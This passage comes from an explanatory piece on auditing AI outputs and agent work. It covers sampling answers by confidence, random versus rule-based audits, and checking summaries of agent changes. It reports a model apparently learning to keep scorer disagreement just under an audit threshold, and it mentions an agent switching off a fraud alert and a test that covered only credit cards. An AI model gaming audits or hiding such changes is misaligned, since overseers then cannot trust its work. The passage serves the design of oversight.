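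A model's own confidence isn't a safe guide to which answers to check either, since confident errors would go unchecked. Choi and colleagues recommend grouping answers by confidence and sampling at random from every group, with more checks for larger groups. With 200 human checks of GPT-5.5's answers, the accuracy estimated this way was typically off by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 4.6 when they checked the same number from each group.

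A fixed rule for choosing which answers to audit also gives the model a way to avoid audits. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* compared random audits with audits of answers on which two automatic scores disagreed by more than a set amount. Per audit, targeted audits worked about as well as random ones, but there was an early sign that the model had learned to keep the disagreement on some answers just below the limit. Qian and Ge (2026), in *From Output Quality to Auditability*, raise the same concern about oversight in general, since an AI system can shape its output to look trustworthy to an auditor.

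Software that lists an agent's changes can help choose which summaries a person checks, by sending them the summary of any work that touched payments, passwords or fraud alerts. This would catch the switched-off alert if someone had told the software to look for changes to fraud alerts, but it would miss a test that covered only credit cards, because the record of changes would look ordinary.

Sometimes nobody can tell in advance what will matter. When Davis wrote his *Hawley* headnote, nothing suggested that the government would later use it against a lumber company. A company should also read a random sample of the summaries that its rules would let through. A sample of 299 a day would miss most rare errors, but any serious error in it would show that the rules had a gap. The engineer could then search the older records for the same kind of change.
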